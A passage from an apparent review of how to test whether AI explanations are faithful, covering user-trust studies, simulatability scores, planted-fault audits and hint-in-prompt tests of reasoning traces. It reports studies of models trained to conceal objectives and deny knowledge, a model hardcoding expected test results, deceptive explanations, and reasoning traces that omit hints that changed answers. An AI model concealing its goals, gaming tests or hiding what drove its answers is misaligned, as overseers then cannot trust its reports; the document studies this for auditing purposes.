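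Trust fell mainly among people who noticed something wrong. People who missed an error in a flawed text gave the system an average trust score of 3.12, almost the same as people who had read a sound text, while those who reported an error gave it 1.99. Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice and the most common in reasoning that Park and colleagues collected from six current models.

A confident tone also made errors harder to notice. When Park and colleagues reworded some of the texts with phrases such as "it is evident that", people reported errors 40.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.0 percent for the original wording. Average trust was 2.70 in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at trust would not have discovered that people were reading less critically.

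These results show that trust responds to an explanation's content. Contradictions and invented details lowered trust by about a point. Missing steps lowered it by 0.37, which was statistically significant, though Park and colleagues describe trust as largely unchanged. All of these were flaws in the reasoning, but an explanation with flawed reasoning can still be faithful. If a model skipped a step, a text that also skips it describes the model more accurately than one that fills it in. Readers who trusted the complete text more would then prefer the less faithful explanation.

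Park and colleagues did not test whether any of their texts were faithful. They had GPT-4V write the sound versions, edited those to create the flawed ones, and paired every situation with both a correct and an incorrect verdict. The sound texts described the pictures accurately, but that doesn't mean they accurately described how a model reached a verdict.

False explanations can also persuade people. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated the truth of news headlines or trivia statements before and after an AI gave its opinion. When the AI wrongly labeled a false headline as true, people's belief in the headline rose by 0.71 points on a five-point scale. A false explanation added another 0.32 points. People did pick up on some flaws, since explanations were less convincing when their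 conclusions did not follow from their premises.

Danry and colleagues call an explanation deceptive when it supports the wrong verdict about a news headline. They produced both honest and deceptive explanations by having GPT-3 complete "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", so the verdict was fixed before the model gave any reasons. The honest explanations were more accurate about the news but no more likely to be faithful to the model.

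## Predicting the model's behaviour as a test

In most of the experiments so far, people judged something about the world, such as whether a tweet was offensive or an answer to an exam problem was correct. An explanation can help with such a task just by giving information about the tweet or the problem. Researchers can instead ask people to predict what the model will output. The correct prediction is then whatever the model outputs, even if that output is wrong.

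*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) describes the difference using two boundaries. One divides inputs by their true labels and the other by the labels the model gives, so the model errs wherever the boundaries differ. In a bird identification experiment, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) scored participants on whether they picked the right bird and whether they picked the one the model had picked. Someone who knows birds well can identify the right bird and still fail to predict the model's mistakes.

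*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that faithfulness concerns only whether an explanation describes the model, so prediction tasks at least test the right thing. An explanation that is merely persuasive is also less useful in these tasks. In the earlier example, the classifier flags messages for naming a religious group, but the highlights mark a slur. A moderator who believes the highlights will probably still judge a message correctly, but will wrongly predict that the classifier would not flag it without the slur.

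People can predict a model's behaviour well without making good decisions. Buçinca and colleagues found that results on prediction tasks did not indicate which explanations would help people with real decisions.

### Same input or changed input

Simulatability tests come in two forms, both of which Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict the output for a changed version of the input, called a counterfactual input.

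Forward simulation can be too easy, because many explanations reveal the model's output. Even Jacovi and Goldberg's random heat map, which marks punctuation when the classifier is wrong, could help. A moderator who sees an obviously offensive message with only its commas in red can infer that the classifier did not flag it. The heat map does not help the moderator predict the output for a counterfactual input, such as the same message without its slur. The moderator already knows what the classifier did with the original message, and randomly chosen words give no hint of what it will do with the edited one.

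In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both forms of the test with four precautions that no earlier study had combined. In the forward test, they explained one set of examples and tested people on another. They measured how well people predicted the model's outputs before seeing any explanations. They chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which meant people could not succeed by giving the true answer, and they required a prediction for every input. For the counterfactual test, they also chose changes to the inputs so that the model's output stayed the same half the time.

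Hase and Bansal asked 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics to make more than 2,100 predictions about two kinds of model. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Of five explanation methods, LIME improved predictions about the income model by 11 points, and a method that explains an output by showing a similar known case improved predictions on counterfactual inputs by 9.5 points. None of the other differences was significant. Hase and Bansal made twenty such comparisons, so they could expect about one significant result by chance, and they found only two.

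A faithful explanation may not help people predict a model's behaviour. In one case, the model had called "a bittersweet film" positive, and a method called Anchor explained this with the rule that reviews containing "bittersweet" are very likely to get a positive label. The review was then changed to have "teary" in place of "bittersweet", along with two other new words, and the model called it negative. The rule could be accurate and still not help anyone predict the new label, because it covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet".

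Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed them why the system gave its output. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with an estimated change of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points in correct predictions. The ratings were therefore a poor indicator of whether people could predict the model's behaviour.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write about their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too, even though they can't. Chen and colleagues defined an explanation's precision as the share of these expectations that match the model's answers, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer.

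GPT-4, for example, answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork. But it answered no when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there. On yes-or-no questions of this kind, precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4. Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01), although different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other (0.39). So readers could not pick out the explanations that would mislead them about the model.

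A precision of 80 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often readers would have been right with no explanation. Hong and Roth (2026) made this comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Their 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4 percent of the time without its explanations and 63.4 percent with them, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Prediction tasks let researchers detect this kind of false understanding, but they don't prevent it.

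### Normalized simulatability gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, uses counterfactual simulation to score faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour.

To produce the score, the researchers first give a model a question, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and collect its answer and explanation. They then pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two respects, perhaps age. A predictor sees the first patient, the model's answer and the second patient, and predicts the model's answer for the second. It predicts again after also seeing the explanation. Finally, the researchers run the model on the second patient and check both predictions. Over many such pairs, they calculate:

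normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79. The gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the score is 0.30, meaning the explanations eliminated 30 percent of the predictor's errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 would give the same score. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative score means the predictor did worse with the explanations.

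Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of inputs from datasets about health, business and ethics. Five language models, rather than people, made the predictions, and four of them were also among the 18 tested. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with scores from 11 to 37 percent.

The scores behind these averages varied widely by subject. The average score was 43 percent for predicting diabetes but only 6 percent for moral dilemmas about who should die in a traffic accident. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30 percent, so its explanations made the predictors worse.

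Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened with 5 to 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, so its explanation was clearly unfaithful. But the predictors might have been wrong in some cases even without the explanation, so not every explanation counted as highly misleading necessarily misled them.

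Inconsistent answers from the model also limit the score. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly on the same questions and found that a predictor who always knew its most common answer would score only 78 percent. The model's explanations scored 36 percent, so inconsistency accounts for part of the shortfall but not most of it.

The score also depends on the predictor. The explanations raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest predictor, from 79.4 to 84.2 percent, and that of Qwen3-32B from 65.0 to 76.9 percent. By the formula, the same explanations score 23 percent with Gemini 3 Flash and 34 percent with Qwen3-32B. Results with people may differ from both. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations improved a weaker language model's predictions by about 30 points, a stronger one's by about 15, and people's by only 2.

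### Better predictions for other reasons

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's output by revealing that output. For example, "I would flag this message" reveals what a classifier did but gives no reason for it. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction for this. They define an explanation as leaking if an observer can predict the output from it without seeing the input. They calculate how much explanations improve prediction accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then average the two results with equal weight.

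For example, suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 0.80 to 1.00. The other 10 do not leak and lower accuracy from 0.70 to 0.50. Accuracy over all 100 rises by 16 points, but the adjusted score is the average of the two groups' changes, +20 and −20, which is zero.

Correcting for leaking can reverse a ranking. In a test on common-sense questions, a language model acted as the observer. It predicted 92.3 percent of one system's answers from that system's explanations, and 90.1 percent of people's answers from the explanations they had written. After the correction, the system's explanations scored −1.3 and the people's scored 14.7. Leaking makes raw accuracy a poor measure, but Hase and colleagues do not regard it as a fault, since they estimate that 85 percent of the people's explanations for these questions leaked. Counterfactual inputs reduce the problem, because an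 explanation that states the original output does not reveal the output for the changed input.

General knowledge is harder to exclude. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers on a set of examples, half of which the classifiers got wrong. A predictor that always gave the true label would therefore score 0.5. Yet on several datasets, predictors that knew nothing about the classifiers except their task and class names scored above 0.7, which requires correctly predicting at least 40 percent of the classifiers' mistakes.

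Adding explanations did little to change the predictors' answers. One method explained how a classifier recognized dentists' biographies by listing words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed academic words such as "professor" that counted against the class. The predictors averaged 0.712 with either method on the set of professions that included dentists. When Poché and colleagues hid the class names to make the predictors use the explanations, an explanation that only revealed the hidden name beat every real method, although it gave no information about how the classifier worked.

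The formula subtracts how well a predictor does without the explanation, which corrects for knowledge the predictor already had but not for knowledge the explanation supplies. If the predictor learns from an explanation that a certain heart reading is a sign of disease, it will get better at predicting any competent model, including one that ignored the reading in this case. This probably matters less in Mayne and colleagues' data, because the models gave the true answer only about 58 percent of the time, so knowing the medical facts would not have been enough to predict their answers. But the predictors were also language models, and may have shared the other models' misconceptions.

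Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The outside model had no access to how the original had reached its answer, but its explanation helped nearly as much:

| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with outside explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
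| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Outside explanations thus provided about 90 percent of the benefit. The models may use similar criteria, so that one model's account is roughly true of another. Or any argument for the original answer may help, because it encourages the predictor to expect the same answer again. When the model did repeat its answer, predictors wrongly expected a change in 17 to 39 percent of cases without explanations, depending on the predictor, and in 12 to 20 percent with them. An argument from any source could have produced this reduction.

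The models' own explanations still did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which is the strongest evidence in the study that they contain information specific to the model. If the baseline were the outside explanations instead of no explanation, the scores would be roughly 3 to 6 percent. That baseline is probably too strict, since it gives a model no credit for a true explanation that an outsider could also have guessed. But a score of 35 percent does not mean that a model's explanations revealed that much about it.

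### Postcode and race

An explanation can also predict a model's behaviour perfectly while giving the wrong cause. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose AI system learns to predict loan defaults from applicants' postcodes, which may correlate with racial origin. If the model instead used race while its explanations cited the postcode, the explanations could still predict its decisions to the extent that the two correlate.

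In an invented town, every white applicant lives in the North postcode and every black applicant lives in the South. A model receives each applicant's race, postcode, income and age. It refuses every black applicant and accepts every white one, ignoring everything except race. It explains each refusal by saying that the applicant lives in the South. This explanation is false, but an observer who believes it will predict every decision correctly. If the observer would have been right 70 percent of the time without the explanation, the score is (1.00 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 1, the highest possible. Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof that an explanation can match a model's decisions perfectly and still mislead depends on the same kind of correlation.

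Whether the test exposes the explanation depends on the counterfactual inputs:

| Changed applicant | Prediction from the explanation | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Black, South, higher income | Refuse | Refuse |
| White, North | Accept | Accept |
| Black, North | Accept | Refuse |
| White, South | Refuse | Accept |

The explanation gives wrong predictions only when race changes without postcode, or postcode without race. Tests that change income, or that change race and postcode together, do not expose the error.

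Mayne and colleagues take their counterfactual inputs from real records, because artificial changes can produce absurd cases, such as patients whose medical details contradict each other. But in this town, race and postcode match in every real record, so the explanation would get a perfect score under their method. Even if 5 percent of applicants lived in a postcode that didn't match their race, the explanation would still predict 95 percent of decisions and score 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83. A researcher who suspected that race mattered would have to invent such applicants, or report results for the real ones separately, and would then find the explanation wrong for all of them.

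Even a mixed set of applicants doesn't help if the model never receives their race. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) considers programs that infer race from the postcode and then decide by race. The postcode explanation would correctly predict what happens when an applicant moves, and changing the applicant's race would have no effect because race is not an input. Yet the explanation would omit that the program uses the postcode as a substitute for race. The paper compares this with a program that selects postcodes for reasons unrelated to race, and finds that the two are hard to tell apart by measuring associations without looking inside them. Its method searches the program's code for an intermediate step that stands in for race.

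### Whether faithfulness is just predictive accuracy

One could reply that an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour to be faithful. Mayne and colleagues come close to this view when they compare a language model's explanations to methods such as LIME, which build a simple model to imitate a complicated one near a particular input. Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor has to be a person.

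This reply can handle the first version of the postcode example if the relevant inputs include mixed applicants, because the explanation then predicts badly and counts as unfaithful. But then no finite test can show that an explanation is faithful, since the next invented applicant might always reveal a new error. If the relevant inputs include only those that occur in the town, the test is practical, but the explanation counts as perfectly faithful even though the model never used the postcode.

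The reply also makes faithfulness depend on who is reading. Chen and colleagues note that a model's raw weights describe it perfectly but would not help a person predict anything. Mayne and colleagues found that reasoning traces from the Qwen 3 models helped predictors less than the models' explanations did, possibly because the traces were more than five times as long. A low score may show only that the predictor could not find or use the information it was given.

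Another difficulty is that a reasoning trace can contain enough for an observer to reproduce the model's answer and still leave out a hint in the prompt, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out. The paper suggests that such traces may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A test based only on prediction would not count the omission as a defect until someone changed the hint.

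Above all, the reply no longer addresses how the model reached its output. The networks that He and colleagues examined gave the same answers but differed internally, so an explanation that predicts one network's answers predicts the others' equally well. This may not matter to someone who only wants to forecast decisions, such as a clerk who needs to know which applicants the bank will refuse next month. The clerk can rely on the postcode explanation as long as the town stays the same. But if an engineer believed that explanation and removed the postcode from the model, the model would still refuse exactly the same people.

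## Finding faults in the model as a test

The engineer who removed the postcode failed because nobody had discovered that the model used race. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people make that kind of discovery. They give people a model with a fault, such as the classifier that flags messages for naming a religious group, and ask what is wrong with it. As in a prediction task, the right answer is a fact about the model, not the world. But people also have to name the cause, so the postcode explanation would fail this test even though it predicted every decision.

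To score the answers, a researcher has to know what the model relies on, which is hard to establish for an ordinary model. Researchers therefore usually plant the fault by training a model on data in which a wrong cue always accompanies the right label. They then add the cue to new inputs to check that it changes the model's output.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known early example is in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs. All the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and none of the husky photographs did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise.

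Twenty-seven graduate students who had studied machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's heat maps. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow rose from 12 to 25.

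This is better evidence of faithfulness than a gain in judging animals would be, because the classifier did use the snow. But almost half of the students had already suspected the snow from the predictions alone. All the students answered the same questions twice, and no control group answered the second time without seeing explanations. The study also didn't include a classifier without this fault, so a display that marked the background of every photograph, regardless of the model, might have worked as well.

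Colin and colleagues later repeated the husky task with a comparison group and scored people on how well they predicted the classifier's answers. Three heat-map methods significantly improved their scores. No method significantly helped when the task was to understand a model's failures on a large collection of everyday photographs.

Ribeiro and colleagues also had people repair a classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones. It had learned to use words, such as author names, that would not help with other texts. People with no training in machine learning read LIME's explanations and marked words to delete, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. Its accuracy on new websites improved. Deleting words that the classifier ignored should have changed little, so the explanations probably pointed to words it used. However, the experiment did not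 test a plain list of the words most typical of each group in the training data, which might have led people to the same deletions.

### Faults that nobody has mentioned

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the breeds the model predicted and heat maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Some models had learned from wrong labels or had lost part of their training. Participants rejected these mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, not because of the heat maps.

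One model relied on the background. Most participants said that its heat maps did not mark the part of the picture they expected. Yet its median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the type of heat map, and some people still recommended it. In a separate automatic test on birds and dogs, heat maps marked a background that the model relied on. People can therefore fail to reject a faulty model even when the explanation shows the fault, so their failure to reject it in this kind of study is weak evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

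In practice, a tester may not know what fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, warned some of their 200 participants that the model might rely on wrong cues and did not warn the rest. Some participants saw heat maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced the model, and some saw concept scores, which measure how much a model depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes. A control group saw only predictions. The table shows participants' median ratings of whether they would deploy the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

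| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model, and only when warned about the cue. The paper concludes that none of the methods was effective when people did not know about the cue. This seems slightly harsh, because all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, and the paper marks those results as statistically significant. Heat maps and concept scores made people who had not been warned doubt the faulty model more than the sound one, but not enough to reject it.

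Unknown cues are hard to find partly because a heat map can only mark what is in the picture. In another part of the study, a model had learned to associate a hospital's tag on hand X-rays with young children. Its heat maps marked the tag on X-rays that had one, but a tester who looked only at X-rays without tags would never see it marked. Heat maps also tended to make the opposite error, marking the tag even for a model that ignored it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods for this purpose, and is more hopeful that some of them can reveal unknown cues.

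Willingness to deploy a model is also a poor measure of whether people have found its faults. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, report that people in their pilot studies called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore asked participants directly which features affected a model's classifications. The model classified pictures of two invented animals that differed in the position of their legs, but it also used their color and the shape of the blocks they were made of.

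The main study had 240 participants, of whom 192 gave valid answers. One group saw only 50 pictures sorted by the model's output, and correctly identified features as relevant or irrelevant 80.8 percent of the time. A second group saw pictures that changed gradually until the model's answer changed, and scored 84.5 percent, which was not significantly better. A third group saw highlighted regions for concepts that a program had found inside the model, and scored 32.2 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

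The averages hide a real benefit of the changing pictures. Of the people who saw them, 82 percent discovered that color mattered, compared with 59 percent of those who saw only sorted pictures. But the background also shifted slightly in the changing pictures, and some people wrongly concluded that it mattered too. Without the group that saw only outputs for comparison, the 84.5 percent result would have looked like a clear success for the explanations.

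### Hidden objectives in language models

Marks and colleagues (2025) set a harder version of the task. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its outputs, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams who did not know the objective searched for it with auditing tools, and three found it. Four teams is a small sample, and a team's success does not show which of its tools helped. The same people also cannot repeat the test once they know the answer.

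Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. The investigator had up to ten guesses about each model. It found the behavior 35.5 percent of the time by chatting alone and 58.0 percent of the time with the best tool. That tool collected the model's continuations of many different text openings, which required neither an explanation of the model nor access to its internals.

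Tools that examined a model's internals helped with some models, but on average they made the investigator perform worse on models whose training had explicitly penalized confessions. Sometimes a tool found good evidence and the investigator failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. A tool that breaks internal activity into recognizable features found features for the input and output formats of these problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code.

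Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Here, too, the most effective methods for uncovering the fact used only inputs and outputs. Methods that read the models' internals were less effective but still beat simple baselines.

Neither benchmark compares true explanations with false ones. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using 720 small language models. Each model made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a randomly chosen rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. The researchers trained some models to explain their decisions with the true rule and others to give a false rule based on different facts. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and tried to work out the rule. The rules were random, so knowing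 about cars would not have helped.

The table shows how well the investigator identified the facts in the rule. The F1 score is 100 if the investigator names all the right facts and no others.

| What the investigator saw with the ten decisions | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.1 | 64.2 |
| The model's explanations | 80.5 | 56.2 |
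| Importance scores from the model's internals | 75.7 | 75.6 |

This is close to the control proposed earlier, in which explanations differ only in whether they are true of the model. True explanations helped the investigator a great deal, while false ones did harm. When the investigator then predicted 90 further decisions, true explanations raised its accuracy from 73.0 to 81.8 percent, and false ones lowered it from 75.0 to 73.1 percent, a drop within the margin of error. Researchers can therefore use this kind of task to distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, at least when the investigator is a capable language model and the rules are simple.

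The importance scores in the last row come from relevance patching, the best of the internal methods. Most of the others added nothing reliable. The logit lens, for example, gave output that depended mainly on which fact it was describing and hardly at all on whether the rule used that fact. Zhong and colleagues warn that many evaluations would miss this failure, because an investigator with a useless tool can still succeed by questioning the model or watching its outputs.

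### The case for downstream tasks

Some interpretability researchers want to use such tasks to validate their methods. Sam Marks of Anthropic argues in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* that using insights to solve a problem no one else can, even a toy problem, is evidence that the insights are "real and significant". Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the problems it ultimately wants to solve. Barez, Haklay and colleagues similarly want to judge interpretability research by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field.

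Researchers can easily find a pattern in a network, give it a persuasive name and be wrong about it. Using the pattern to find a fault that someone else has planted is a good test of their interpretation, because they could fail it.

Marks's condition that no one else can solve the problem matters a great deal. In *AuditBench*, the investigator discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 of 16 with the tool that finds internal features, and 15 of 16 by collecting text continuations. The features' success is less impressive as validation because an easier method did better. They may still have been accurate, since they led the investigator to ask about AI policy. Marks takes a similar view in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, which advises leaving problems that show up readily in a model's behavior to standard techniques.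 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* likewise tells researchers to try simple methods such as prompting first.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behavior changes a small and fairly readable part of it, while faults that arise in ordinary training may be more spread out. Cywiński and colleagues worried that their small training sets would make internal methods look unrealistically good, so they mixed in ten times as much unrelated text. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a mostly favorable review of Nanda's proposal, objects that the proposal does not explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. A method could find every planted fault and miss every natural one, and researchers would have no list of the natural faults to check it against.

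A method that finds natural faults may still produce mostly false explanations. Suppose only one in five of its heat maps for the husky classifier marks the snow and the rest mark something irrelevant. If the errors are independent, someone who looks at ten heat maps has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89 chance of seeing the snow marked at least once. A skilled tester who checked everything the heat maps marked would probably find the fault, but a user who saw a single heat map would have an 80 percent chance of being misled.

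### A control using another model's explanations

An explanation that helps people find faults may still contain information that didn't come from the model. Some recent methods use a second language model to describe the first one's internal activity in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. For the language model Llama 3, the better method was right 64 percent of the time, the same as a model that received only the original text. In other experiments, the describing model contained information that the described model lacked, and its answers often came from that information.

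One way to detect this is to show people explanations of a different model. Unlike random placebo highlights, these look sensible, because they come from the same method and fit the same inputs. Suppose a researcher has a faulty classifier that flags messages for naming a religious group and a sound one that flags them for insults. The researcher picks 40 messages on which the two give the same outputs, and asks testers whether the faulty classifier relies on anything it should not. The researcher repeats this with many such pairs, each with a different fault, and gets these results:

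| What testers saw with the messages and outputs | Faults found |
|---|---|
| The faulty classifier's explanations | 70% |
| The sound classifier's explanations | 40% |
| Nothing more | 40% |

Testers in the top two rows saw the same messages, outputs and kind of display, so the 30-point difference between them must come from which model the explanations described. The equal scores in the bottom two rows suggest that having something to read did not help in itself.

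The bottom row is still needed, because the other model's explanations can make testers do worse. For example, highlighted insults might reassure testers and lower their score to 20 percent. The gap between the top two rows would then be 50 points, but the real explanations would account for only 30 of them. The false rules in *Pando* had this kind of effect.

The middle row also gives the false alarm rate. Its testers saw exactly what they would have seen if the researcher had asked them about the classifier without the fault, so 40 percent of them would have called that one faulty too. If half of all classifiers are faulty, the chance that a classifier called faulty has the fault is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or about 64 percent, compared with 50 percent without explanations. The explanations carry information about the model, but testers relying on them would be wrong more than a third of the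 time when they reported a fault.

The comparison with outputs alone favors LIME, which runs the model on many altered inputs to make each explanation, whereas these testers saw only 40 outputs. Testers who could submit their own messages might delete the group's name, see the flag disappear and find 80 percent of the faults without any explanation. The 30-point difference would still show that the explanations contained information about the model, but testing the model directly would have been a better way to get it.

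## Tests applied to the model itself

The better automatic scores depend on what the model does when something changes, while user performance on a fixed set of outputs does not. This gives those scores an advantage over user studies, although a defender of user studies could rightly object that automatic scores, the only alternative, often contradict one another.

In a direct test of faithfulness, the researcher changes the input or the model and checks whether the output responds as the explanation implies. The moderators in the replacement argument could not tell the two classifiers apart, but a researcher can do so by deleting the slur from a message and running both classifiers again. Highlights on the slur pass this test for the classifier that relied on it and fail for the other. Prediction tasks are close to direct tests. Normalized simulatability gain, for example, also requires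 running the model on changed inputs, but the score depends partly on how well the predictor uses the explanation.

### Removing or keeping the highlighted words

If a classifier relied on the highlighted words, deleting them should lower its score, and keeping only those words should preserve it. DeYoung and colleagues turned these two expectations into measures in 2020, which Shanklin and colleagues define as follows:

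sufficiency = score for the full message − score for the highlighted words alone

comprehensiveness = score for the full message − score for the message without the highlighted words

The score is the probability that the classifier assigns to its original answer. Faithful highlights should have high comprehensiveness. They should also have low sufficiency, because the other words add little.

Suppose a classifier gives a message a score of 0.90 for being offensive. The score is 0.85 with only the four highlighted words and 0.80 without them. Sufficiency is then 0.05, which is very good, and comprehensiveness is 0.10, which is poor. Both results can be correct if, for example, the message contains a slur and a threat, either of which is enough for a flag. If only the slur is highlighted, the message is still flagged when just those words are kept, but deleting them changes the score little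 because the threat is still there.

The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the classifier flags a message only if it contains a slur and addresses someone directly, and the highlights mark only the slur. Deleting the slur might lower the score from 0.90 to 0.10, while the slur alone might score 0.15. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.80, which is very good, and sufficiency would be 0.75, which is very poor.

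Redundant evidence makes both heat-map methods and the measures that grade them less reliable. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested heat maps on six models that followed planted rules. When any one of several trigger words was enough to satisfy the rule, methods that remove one word at a time did poorly: only about 65 percent of the words they ranked highest were real triggers. Methods that remove words in many combinations scored 97 to 99 percent.

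Good sufficiency is also weak evidence of faithfulness if any other words would have preserved the model's answer just as well. In the tweet experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, for example, four random words usually preserved the classifier's answer. A researcher therefore needs to compare the highlighted words with the same number of random ones.

A more serious problem is that the altered messages may be unlike anything in the training data. Deleting "vermin" and "country" from "You people are vermin, go back to your country" leaves the classifier with "You people are, go back to your". Its score may fall because it relied on the missing words or because it has never processed such a broken sentence. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a basic limitation of these tests.

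Researchers can reduce the problem by replacing words instead of deleting them, such as changing "vermin" to "neighbors". But the new word has its own meaning, and a friendly word might lower the score more than a neutral one. Researchers can also remove the highlighted words from the training data and retrain the classifier, so that it has been trained on text with gaps. But the test then measures the retrained classifier, which may have learned to rely on different features from the original.

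### Planting a hint in the prompt

Deleting highlighted words does not work as a test of a reasoning trace, because the trace may not mention the words that affected the answer. Researchers can instead add something to the prompt that could change the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. They ask a language model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer more often than it would by chance, the hint must have caused some of the switches, and in those cases a faithful trace should mention it.

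Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 by adding biasing cues to prompts, such as sample questions whose answers followed a positional pattern. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) then used six kinds of hint to test models trained to produce long reasoning traces. When a hint had changed the answer, 25 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39 percent of DeepSeek-R1's acknowledged it. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so treating length as a sign of openness would have misled a reader.

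Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. People who read only the answer would therefore usually miss the hint, even when the trace mentioned it.

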